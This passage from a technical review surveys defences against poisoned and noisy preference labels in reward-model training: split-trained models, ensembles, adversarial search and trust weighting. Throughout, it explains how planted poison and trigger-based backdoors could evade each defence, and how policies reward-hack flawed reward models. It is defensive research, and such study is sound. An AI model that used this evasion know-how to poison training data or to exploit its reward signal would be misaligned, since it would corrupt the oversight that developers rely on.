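Wang and colleagues clean the labels after training a full set of models. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, filter them during training, with a method called Collaborative Reward Modeling. It trains two reward models side by side and repeats these steps:

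1. At the start of each pass through the data, sort the comparisons from the largest gap to the smallest, so that the easy ones come first.
2. For each batch, have both models compute the gap between the chosen and rejected answers.
3. Keep the comparisons with the largest gaps according to model A and use them to update model B.
4. Use model B's selection to update model A in the same way.

The share kept is $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the estimated proportion of bad labels. With $\eta = 0.4$, each model learns from the 60% of the batch that the other ranks highest. The exchange is meant to stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes, and it worked better than having each model select its own data.

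The team trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets after flipping none, 20% or 40% of the labels. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives the accuracy percentages for two of the datasets.

| Training data | Labels flipped | Ordinary reward model | Collaborative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 66.5 | 77.6 |
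| HH-RLHF | 20% | 65.8 | 76.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 64.4 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward | 0% | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward | 20% | 69.4 | 78.8 |
| Skywork-Reward | 40% | 60.6 | 69.4 |

The results for the third dataset, UltraFeedback, are harder to interpret because the published results for the ordinary model at 40% repeat a row from the HH-RLHF results.

On Skywork-Reward, which its developers had already filtered carefully, the method helped much more after the team flipped some labels, as one would expect if it was avoiding them. On HH-RLHF, the improvement was largest when the team flipped no labels. That improvement may have come from errors already in the data or from the easy-to-hard ordering, so it is weak evidence that the method found the flipped labels.

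Accuracy also fell in some categories, which the average doesn't show. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.2% on reasoning, but fell from 71.2% to 68.9% on safety and from 44.1% to 34.9% on difficult chat comparisons. On held-out comparisons from HH-RLHF itself, the method raised accuracy by only about one point.

The method improved policies trained with DPO. With 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to reference answers 80% of the time on helpfulness prompts, compared with 70% for ordinary DPO. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 71% and 61%. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the losses of clean and flipped comparisons, which were further apart than in an ordinary reward model, but they reported no detection rate or false-positive rate.

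Zhang and colleagues mention malicious attacks as a possible source of bad labels, but they added noise only by flipping labels at random. Both models train on the same dataset. If both learned poisoned labels early, those labels would have large gaps, and each model would select them for the other while dropping the honest comparisons that contradict them. Models not trained on the poisoned labels would be more likely to expose them.

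## Reward models trained on disjoint splits of the data

A developer with only one dataset can get reward models that were not trained on a particular label by cutting the dataset into parts that share no comparisons, called disjoint splits or shards, and training one model on each. Researchers have used disjoint splits in reward modelling before, though not as a defence. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate splits, one to train the policy and the other to grade it. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes a looser arrangement, an ensemble in which each model is trained on a random half of the data.

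Whether splitting the data can expose poison depends mostly on how the poisoned examples are distributed across the splits. Random splits spread them evenly, so every model learns the poison, but splitting by data source can confine it to one model.

### Scoring each comparison with models that did not see it

With five splits, the procedure is:

1. Divide the comparisons into five splits, keeping all comparisons with the same prompt together. Near-copies in different splits would let a model judge a label that it has in effect already learned.
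2. Fine-tune one reward model on each split, using the same pretrained model and settings every time.
3. Have all five models compute the gap between the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison.
4. Put the gaps on a common scale.
5. For each comparison, leave out the model that trained on it and summarise the other four gaps.

If $z_{i,k}$ is model $k$'s rescaled gap for comparison $i$, and $k(i)$ is the split that contains the comparison, the summaries are

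$$m_i = \operatorname*{median}_{k \neq k(i)} z_{i,k}, \qquad s_i = \operatorname*{sd}_{k \neq k(i)} z_{i,k}$$

The developer flags a comparison if $m_i$ is well below zero, meaning the outside models contradict the label, or if $s_i$ is unusually large, meaning they differ widely from one another. If the poison reached none of the outside models, $m_i$ should be well below zero and $s_i$ should be small. If it reached one or two of them, $s_i$ should be larger. If it reached all four, the developer can't detect it from either number.

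The median of the reward models' scores is safer to use than the mean. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that one altered value can move a mean by any amount but a median only slightly, and uses this to guarantee that a prediction withstands a stated number of altered training items.

A developer who wants to detect bad labels needs the reward models to differ only in their labels, which means using the same pretrained model throughout, even though the usual advice for ensembles is to make the members as different as possible. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on different pretrained models picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, even when trained on the same comparisons. Some disagreement unrelated to the labels will remain even with a shared pretrained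 model. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) found inconsistent scores between reward models on many public datasets, which they attributed to the randomness of training and to small training sets, and splitting the data makes those sets even smaller.

### Putting the gaps on a common scale

Using gaps removes the models' different zero points, which can vary from prompt to prompt, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. But the size of a gap still depends on how careful the annotators were. Under the formula from the previous section, $g = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, a model whose annotators make random errors on 2% of a set of similar comparisons learns a gap of about 3.9, while one whose annotators err on 20% learns a gap of about 1.4. The two models prefer the same answer, but the standard deviation of their gaps is 1.25, so a detector that looks for large spreads might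 flag the pair.

One remedy is to divide each model's gaps by their typical size on a reference set $R$ that none of the models trained on:

$$z_{i,k} = \frac{d_{i,k}}{\operatorname*{median}_{j \in R} |d_{j,k}|}$$

A typical gap then has size 1 for every model. The labels in the reference set don't need to be trustworthy, because the absolute value of a gap is the same whichever answer the annotator chose. Counting votes would be simpler, but four votes can't distinguish a near-tie from a confident contradiction.

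Some effects of careless labelling remain after rescaling. In Wu's experiments, flipping 10% of the labels at random reversed the reward model's preference on 11% of pairs, and flipping half reversed it on 44%. Rescaling also makes a model that has learned very little look as confident as the others, because it stretches that model's random variation to the same typical size.

### Random splits give every model the same poison

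Suppose that 100 of 100,000 comparisons are poisoned and the developer assigns comparisons to five splits at random. Each split receives about 20 poisoned comparisons, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 4$. The poison rate in each split is typically between 0.08% and 0.12%, close to the overall rate of 0.1%. All five models therefore learn from nearly the same proportion of poisoned data and may make the same mistakes.

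With five poisoned comparisons, a given split contains none with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, and at least one of the five splits contains none about 96% of the time. But five comparisons in 100,000 is a poison rate of 0.005%, far below the rates at which the attacks described so far succeeded.

Using more splits raises the chance that some models train on no poisoned data, but it leaves less training data for each one. The table shows the probability that a given split contains no poison when the dataset has 100,000 comparisons.

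| Poisoned comparisons | 5 splits of 20,000 | 20 splits of 5,000 | 100 splits of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.006 | 0.37 |

The developer would need about 145 splits of about 690 comparisons each to give each model a 50% chance of being trained on none of 100 poisoned comparisons. With random halves of the data, as in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, that chance is only 3% even if just five comparisons are poisoned.

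A split can contain some poisoned labels and still be useful if it has enough honest labels on the same topic to outweigh them. But random splitting divides the honest labels along with the poisoned ones, so their proportions stay about the same. In the previous section's example, an attacker flipped 800 of the 1,000 labels on one topic. Each of five random splits would contain about 200 comparisons on that topic, about 160 of them flipped. With about 80% of the topic's labels false in each split, all five models would prefer the worse answer by a similar margin.

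The Best-of-Venom attack would probably have escaped detection as well. Each split would have contained about 400 of its 2,000 poisoned HH-RLHF comparisons, the same rate of a little over 4% that had made the full reward model favour the target name.

### Letting the splits follow the source

If all 100 poisoned comparisons come from one supplier, and that supplier's data makes up one of the five splits, the poison rate is 0.5% in that split and zero in the other four. The model trained on that split should stand out from the others.

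Splitting by source can detect poisoning even when the attacker has written most of the labels on a topic. Suppose five suppliers each provide 20,000 comparisons. One supplies 800 of the 1,000 comparisons on a topic and flips all 800 labels, while the other four each supply 50 honest ones.

| Training arrangement | False labels on the topic | What the models learn | Judgement on the flipped labels |
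|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all data | 800 of 1,000 | The worse answer wins | Upheld |
| Five random splits | About 160 of 200 in each | The worse answer wins in all five | Upheld by the outside models |
| Five splits by supplier | 800 of 800 in one, 0 of 50 in the rest | The worse answer wins in one | Contradicted by the outside models |

When the developer trains on pooled data, each label counts equally, so the attacker can outweigh the other suppliers by submitting more labels. If the data is split by source, the attacker's 800 labels influence only one of the five models. Splitting works only if 50 comparisons, together with what the models learn from other topics, are enough to teach the right preference. If the attacker is the only supplier for a subject, the other four models can only extrapolate from other topics.

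The procedure becomes less reliable when an attacker controls several of the five sources. If the attacker controls two, the procedure still compares a poisoned label against three clean outside models and one corrupt one. But it compares an honest label on the same topic against two of each, so the honest label's median gap falls close to zero. If the attacker controls three, it compares poisoned labels against two clean and two corrupt models, and honest labels against one clean and three corrupt, so it flags the honest labels.

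Something similar happens when the developer groups annotators instead of suppliers. If an attacker runs five accounts and the developer randomly sorts all accounts into five groups, the attacker's accounts will land in an average of 3.4 groups. Repeating the procedure with new groupings might reveal which accounts are associated with the odd results, but each repetition requires training five more models.

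Even a single corrupt source may be hard to spot from its overall disagreement rate. The clean HH-RLHF model of Baumgärtner and colleagues contradicted 28% of ordinary labels. Suppose a supplier provides 20,000 comparisons, 100 of them poisoned. If the outside models contradict 28% of the ordinary labels and all 100 poisoned ones, the supplier's overall rate rises from 28% to 28.4%. Chance alone would produce differences of about that size.

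The developer therefore has to compare sources within narrow groups of comparisons, such as those on one topic or those that share an unusual word. The outside models would disagree with the labels on all 100 poisoned comparisons, a rate that no honest group of that size would approach. Checking the other suppliers' comparisons on the topic also helps, because the corrupt model disagrees with labels there that the other models agree with. It never trained on those labels, so memorisation can't explain the disagreement. However, if the poison depends on a trigger that occurs nowhere else in the data, the developer will have no such comparisons to check.

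### COBRA and the need for trusted feedback

COBRA is a system that sorts feedback by how far it can be trusted before any of it reaches training. Haider and colleagues (2025) designed it for settings in which several organisations share one AI agent and send feedback on its answers. A demonstration page for *COBRA* describes a filter between this feedback and the training process. The filter separates the feedback into a trusted and a suspicious cohort, measures how consistent each is, and combines them into a cleaned and weighted training set. It has three ways of combining them:

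- **Root of Trust** ties the decision to trusted sources, however much other feedback arrives.
- **Dynamic Reliability Weighting** gives trusted feedback more influence when the trusted sources agree with one another.
- **Adaptive Variance Guidance** follows whichever cohort varies less when the feedback becomes unstable.

Under corrupted feedback, accuracy was 48% without protection and 73% with COBRA. On conversational tasks, COBRA improved on the unprotected baseline by 30%. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The demonstration page omits the names of the datasets, the share of malicious feedback, the formulas behind the three rules, the amount of trusted feedback COBRA requires, and the detection and false-positive rates. The gain in accuracy is large, but readers cannot tell how hard the test was without knowing the share of malicious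 feedback.

Following the less variable cohort is risky if attackers coordinate. Ten accounts running the same script would give identical ratings, while ten honest people would differ at least a little, so a rule based only on variance would favor the scripted accounts. The trusted sources presumably prevent this, in which case much of the protection comes from knowing beforehand whom to trust.

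Other methods estimate each annotator's reliability from the feedback itself. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) trains a reward model together with a trust value for each annotator. The value rises if the annotator's labels agree with the current reward, moves towards zero if they seem unrelated to it, and becomes negative if they consistently oppose it. The method then inverts the labels of annotators with negative values, so even consistently false labels provide useful data. But reversing the signs of the reward and every trust value would fit the labels equally well, so the method needs a reliable majority of annotators to find the correct signs. A single trust value per annotator also works poorly against targeted poisoning, because someone who answers honestly 99% of the time would keep a high value while lying about one brand.

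*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) studies a simplified learning problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly and learns from other people's feedback, but some sources lie only in certain contexts. If most sources are hostile in a particular context, the feedback alone does not contain enough information to recover the truth, even by averaging or voting. Methods based on the mean or the median collapsed in the experiments. Outside audits, in which the agent checks some feedback against the truth, are necessary and sufficient to recover it. The part of the loss that depends on audits is inversely proportional to the square root of how often they happen, so auditing four times as often halves it. It also grows with the complexity of the attacker's lying strategy, not with the number of lies.

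Trusted annotators could audit preference data by relabeling some of the contested comparisons. They would need to do this separately for each suspicious topic, because a supplier whose labels generally match theirs might still be lying about that topic.

### Smaller training sets and missing records

Training five models on a fifth of the data each takes about as much computing as training one model on all of it, plus the computing needed to score every comparison five times. The larger drawback is that each model learns from less data and so is less accurate. For common subjects, the loss may be tolerable. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on half of a dataset of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, and their 3-billion-parameter models reached 69.2% accuracy. Baumgärtner and colleagues reached 71.8% with models of the same size on about twice as much data from the same collection,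 although they used a different version of the base model. Accuracy will fall more on rare subjects, and an attacker might well choose one of those.

A developer could keep more data by leaving out one source at a time. Each of the five models then trains on four suppliers' data and checks the fifth supplier's labels. In the earlier example, the model that checks the attacker's 800 labels would have trained on all 200 honest ones. But each model that checks an honest supplier would have trained on 800 false labels on the topic and only 150 honest ones. These models would contradict the honest labels, so the developer would see a conflict between suppliers without knowing who was at fault. This arrangement also takes four times as much computing.

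Both versions require provenance records that link each comparison to a supplier, annotator and delivery batch. Public datasets often lack these records, which leaves the developer little choice but to split at random. Even with the records, splitting by dataset will train two models on the same poisoned comparisons if two datasets contain copies of them, which can easily happen given the overlaps that Li and colleagues traced. Removing the duplicates first avoids this, but the developer then has to decide which source each remaining copy belongs to.

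### Honest sources that look like attackers

A model can also stand out because its annotators sincerely prefer different answers. Nurses might prefer answers that send users to a doctor, while programmers might find the same answers unhelpful. A reward model trained on the nurses' labels would then disagree with the other four on medical questions, as a poisoned one might.

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) assumes that such differences are normal. Its method collects preferences from many clients without seeing their private data. It groups clients with similar preferences into disjoint clusters, trains one model per cluster to choose between two answers, and takes the majority's choice. This is structured almost like a split-based detector, but here disagreement between clusters reflects different tastes. The majority vote still overrules a small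 cluster, whether its members are malicious or merely unusual.

Zhang and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and NVIDIA that put consistency between annotators at only 60–70%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* proposes estimating each annotator's reliability and prioritizing high-consensus labels. This reduces noise, but it can also reduce the influence of annotators with uncommon views, because they depart from the consensus just as someone who clicks at random does. A developer who deletes a whole data source because its reward model disagrees with the others risks losing uncommon views on a larger scale.

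### How many flags would be right

No published study appears to report detection and false-positive rates for disagreement between split-trained reward models on poisoned comparisons. The best available substitute is the clean reward model in Best-of-Venom, which was trained without the poisoned data, as the models for the other sources would be if a split by source confined all the poison to one part. Even that model would have disagreed with fewer than half of the poisoned labels, and its false positives would have included more than a quarter of the ordinary ones. Comparing sources within a topic could improve these rates, but nobody seems to have tried it on poisoned preference data.

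Results from ordinary label errors are not much more encouraging. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a widely used method for finding wrong labels, based on predictions from models that did not train on the items being checked. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested it on scanned documents, where a manual review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of 40,000 test pages. With default settings, the method found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. A simpler rule, which flags every page whose label differs from the model's prediction, found 23.5% to 38.4% of them, depending on the model, and 38.3% to 53.3% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3% to 8%. If the same rates held for a preference dataset with 1% poison, only 3% to 12% of the flags would be correct. These were natural errors, though, and deliberate poison could be easier or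 harder to find.

On preference data, the number of flags varies enormously. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a software library that implements confident learning, on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
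| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues treat these figures as estimates of how noisy each dataset is. Part of the difference may arise because their method judges each answer separately, while HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two answers people preferred. An answer that lost to an excellent one may look good on its own. A developer could not use this method to find poisoned items in SHP. If 0.3% of the items were poisoned and the tool flagged all of them, only about one flag in 160 would be correct, compared with about one in five in PKU-SafeRLHF.

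*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, 2025) trains one model on all the data instead of splitting it. It changes the training objective so that the trained model can estimate how likely each label is to be clean, without a trusted validation set. The method accurately detected wrong labels in controlled datasets, and removing the labels it flagged in HH-RLHF improved several alignment methods. But because the model trains on all the data, it is still exposed to the problem that splitting by source was meant to solve.

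Besides checking recorded labels, splitting the data can help find new responses that the reward models cannot score reliably. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) finds these responses using the standard deviation of scores across reward models trained on different splits or with different random seeds.

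## Reward models that disagree about responses during reinforcement learning

A reward model trained on a carefully checked dataset can still misjudge the new responses that the policy writes during reinforcement learning. These responses have no recorded labels to check, so the developer can only compare the scores that several reward models give them. Researchers have tested this comparison mainly on accidental flaws. It can also expose poison, but only if at least one of the models has not learned it.

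### Measuring disagreement on one response

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, by a team at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, defines disagreement as the standard deviation of $K$ reward models' scores for a single response:

$$U(x,y) = \operatorname{sd}\big(r_1(x,y), \dots, r_K(x,y)\big)$$

The team rescales each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before comparing them. Its experiments use two models, so $U$ is proportional to $|r_1 - r_2|$.

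Rescaling corrects a model's overall offset, but the offset can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that such offsets add to the measured disagreement even though they don't affect which response to a prompt scores highest. A developer can remove them by subtracting each model's average score on several responses to the same prompt. Those responses should be generated before reinforcement learning. Otherwise, a promoted brand name that appears in every response would raise the average too, and the subtraction would hide its effect.

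Reward models also disagree a lot about good answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten separate scoring layers to one shared Gemma model and trained them on the same data. On the better answers in a set of benchmark comparisons, the variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14. A developer therefore needs a baseline from ordinary responses before treating any disagreement as unusual.

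### Searching for responses that only one model scores highly

The NVIDIA team's method, Adv-RM, actively looks for disagreement. It trains a separate adversarial policy to write responses that a target model $r_1$ scores highly and a comparison model $r_2$ scores very low. The adversarial policy's reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

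The threshold $T(x)$ is the target model's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt, and $C$ is large enough that a response that misses the threshold always earns less reward than one that reaches it. The team tried $\lambda$ values of 8, 10 and 12.

The large $\lambda$ matters because two models can agree that a response is good but disagree about how good. If the two models score one response 5 and 3 and another 1 and −1, they disagree by 2 points on both. With $\lambda = 10$, the adversarial policy gets a reward of $5 - 30 = -25$ for the first response and $1 + 10 = 11$ for the second, so it learns to write text that the comparison model scores below average. When the team weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate fell from 92.9% to 16.4%, which suggests that disagreement alone doesn't reliably identify bad responses.

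Adv-RM then keeps only responses whose score from the target model exceeds $T(x)$ and whose value of $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If this value were normally distributed across ordinary responses, at most about 2.5% of them would pass. The team did not measure a false-positive rate.

The main test treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality and used it to label the training data for two smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the response above average while the large model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, counting the best of four attempts at each. Training an ordinary policy against the target model for three times the optimal number of steps succeeded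 on 1.3% of prompts.

The team also attacked three leading public reward models. The table gives the percentage of adversarial responses that the target model ranked above an ordinary response but the judge ranked below it.

| Target model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
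| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

No other attack exceeded 24% with human judges. The reward models' flaws were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, partly because the team used the 70B model as the comparison model when it attacked the 340B one.

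Large disagreement was much more informative than small disagreement. The measure $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality among the adversarial responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. A monitor based on this measure should therefore flag only extreme values.

### Training on the responses it finds

Adv-RM pairs each adversarial response with an ordinary response that scored above average, and labels the ordinary one as preferred. The team added about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 comparisons made the final policy worse, possibly because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

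Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. In the experiments with a known true reward, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so most of the benefit came from quality holding up later in the run. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

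A failed attack is weak evidence that a reward model is safe, because a longer or different search may succeed. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), an attack policy wrote text that became meaningless after a fixed random permutation of the tokens. At first, only 1.1% of this gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's reference answers. By the end of training, all of it did, with an average score of 43.8 compared with GPT-5's 17.5. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives evidence that adversarial training helps. Policies trained on reward models hardened this way moved less from their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. But the judge's preferences did not differ significantly between medium and strong hardening.

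### Averages, lowest scores and variance penalties

Earlier researchers mostly combined the scores of an ensemble into one reward and trained the policy on that. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three formulas:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_k r_k, \qquad r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2$$

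The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a chosen weight $\gamma$. This invented example uses five models and $\gamma = 0.5$:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exploits one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploits all five | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

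Averaging the models' scores gives a higher reward to a response that exploits a single model than to the good answer. The other two formulas avoid this, but all three fail when the exploit works on every model.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on identical data with different seeds, and used a larger model as the standard of true quality. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved true quality over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, quality eventually declined when they averaged the ensemble's scores. In PPO training, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented a decline only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed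 a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

Disagreement rose here without an attacker, as it did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. When the policy trained on the average score, the variance among the five models almost tripled. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and rose by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The penalty prevents some exploitation but makes disagreement less useful as a warning, because the policy gets the most reward from flaws that all the models share.

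### Why different pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles work better when their members have different pretraining. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model several times. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter reward models on a summarisation task.

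| | Shared pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Two models choose the same best summary out of 16 | 57% | 40% |
| Score that other models give to one model's favourite of 64 (its own score: 2.88) | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Win rate of a five-model ensemble (single model: 85.3%) | 87.3% | 90.0% |

A reward model tends to overrate the summary it scores highest, because that summary was selected for its high score. Other reward models scored the summary 0.25 lower when they shared the first model's pretraining and 0.53 lower when they did not, so models with different pretraining revealed about twice as much of the apparent overrating.

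A new fine-tuning seed changes little more than the order of the data and the starting values of the scoring layer. The features that layer uses come mostly from pretraining. If the pretrained model represents confident text and correct text similarly, every reward model fine-tuned from it may learn to reward confidence. A model from another pretraining run may represent the two more distinctly.

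The base model's influence persists through extensive fine-tuning. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. When they scored one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama models favoured words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma models favoured words about relationships. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. An ensemble built on different base models will therefore show some disagreement that is not caused by errors or poison.

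Varying the pretraining also leaves many errors uncorrected. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data used by Eisenstein and colleagues were lists, with no clear difference between preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning on an ensemble with varied pretraining, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so disagreement among them provided little warning. Ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well for close decisions, but far from the training data all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

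Using models from different companies may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the answers of hundreds of models on public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was substantial, and it was higher for more accurate models.

### Agreement can mean a shared error

As with re-scored labels, averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share, and the standard deviation doesn't reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other use of the scores can reveal it either. Leaving out the prompt offsets, the score from model $j$ is

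$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is an error shared by all the models, and $u_j$ is an error specific to model $j$. The scores would be exactly the same if the response really had quality $q + c$ and the models had no shared error.

In their tests on real reward models, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the models' errors all have the same variance, this corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56, and any number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent ones. When five models chose among 32 answers to maths problems, no way of combining their scores clearly beat the plain mean, although the model writing the answers was so weak that only 3% were correct.

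A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as trusted human labels or automatic correctness checks, and may need a lot of it. Afrin and Shihab calculated a statistical bound on the error from 80 pairs of answers, but it was too loose to be informative, and they estimated that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that the models' internal activations sometimes reveal a shared error that doesn't show in their scores. That check fails when the error is internally consistent, as a thoroughly learned poison might be.

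### What carries over to poison

A given flaw produces the same disagreement among reward models whether it is accidental or planted. Suppose five reward models agree, except that poison adds $\delta$ to the score some of them give a promoted brand.

| Poisoned models | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Rise in mean | Rise in lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 δ | 0.2 δ | 0 |
| 2 | 0.49 δ | 0.4 δ | 0 |
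| 3 | 0.49 δ | 0.6 δ | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 δ | 0.8 δ | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | δ | δ |

Disagreement among the five reward models is the same whether one or four are poisoned, so it doesn't show which models are right. Training on the lowest of the five scores stops an attacker from promoting something unless all five models are poisoned. But an attacker who wants the policy to avoid something, such as criticism of a company, could succeed by lowering the score in just one model.

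Models trained on the same poisoned data with different seeds usually belong in the last row, as do models trained on random splits, because random splits spread the poison evenly. Changing the size of the models is unlikely to help. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), poisoning 0.5% of the examples was enough to corrupt reward models of every size tested. Different pretraining probably offers little protection either, because every model still learns from the same flawed labels. At least one model needs preference data from a source the attacker did not reach.

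If there is such a model, Adv-RM's search could find a planted flaw the same way it finds an accidental one. Training on the results might then weaken the poison, since each exploit becomes a rejected answer. However, Adv-RM relies on the comparison model being right. If an attacker had poisoned that model to give low scores to good answers on some topic, the search would find those answers and label them as rejected, and training on them would spread the poison to the target model.

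A trigger in the prompt is harder to detect. Adv-RM varies the responses but takes its prompts from an existing set, so it would miss poison that activates only on a phrase absent from that set. Monitoring during reinforcement learning would also miss such poison if the phrase were absent from the training prompts.

The published success rates do not measure how well disagreement detects poisoning. Adv-RM's attack success and longer stable training both come from accidental flaws in reward models. None of these ensemble studies included an attacker poisoning the reward signal, so none tested the defence against an attacker who knew of it.

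### Later methods rely less on ensembles

Later results cast doubt on the variance penalty. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the penalty with ordinary reinforcement learning and with their own method, which uses one reward model. The table gives the percentage of the policy's answers that beat reference answers.

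| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Variance-penalised ensemble | Single-model method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The penalty worsened results in all four summarisation settings and improved them in both instruction settings. Each ensemble consisted of three smaller models to keep the total size equal, and their smaller size may have put the ensembles at a disadvantage. However, using larger reward models did not improve the ensemble's result in the Pythia 1B setting.

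The single-model method compares each response with others to the same prompt. If $A_j$ is the response's score minus the group's average, $h_j$ is the list of features that feeds the scoring layer, and $\bar h$ is the group's average of those features, then

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

is the smallest change to the scoring layer's weights that would move the response to the other side of the average. Responses with a small $\Delta_j$ have less influence on training, and those with the smallest can have their influence reversed. This targets uncertain judgements. A reward model that has firmly learned a poisoned preference could have a large $\Delta_j$ for the attacker's responses, so the method would leave them almost unchanged.

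*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains a reward model with eight internal experts and then merges them into one ordinary model. When four or six experts were active per token during its training, the merged model generally produced policies with higher true reward than ensembles of four models did, whichever of the three formulas the ensembles used. True reward still declined after its peak. The merged model also gives only one score per response, so a developer has no disagreement to monitor.

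*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for reward-model failures without a comparison model. It trains a policy on the preference data with the labels reversed, so the policy tends to write bad answers, then steers it towards bad answers that the reward model scores highly. If the original labels promoted a brand, the reversed labels would teach the policy to avoid that brand, so the search would probably miss the poison.

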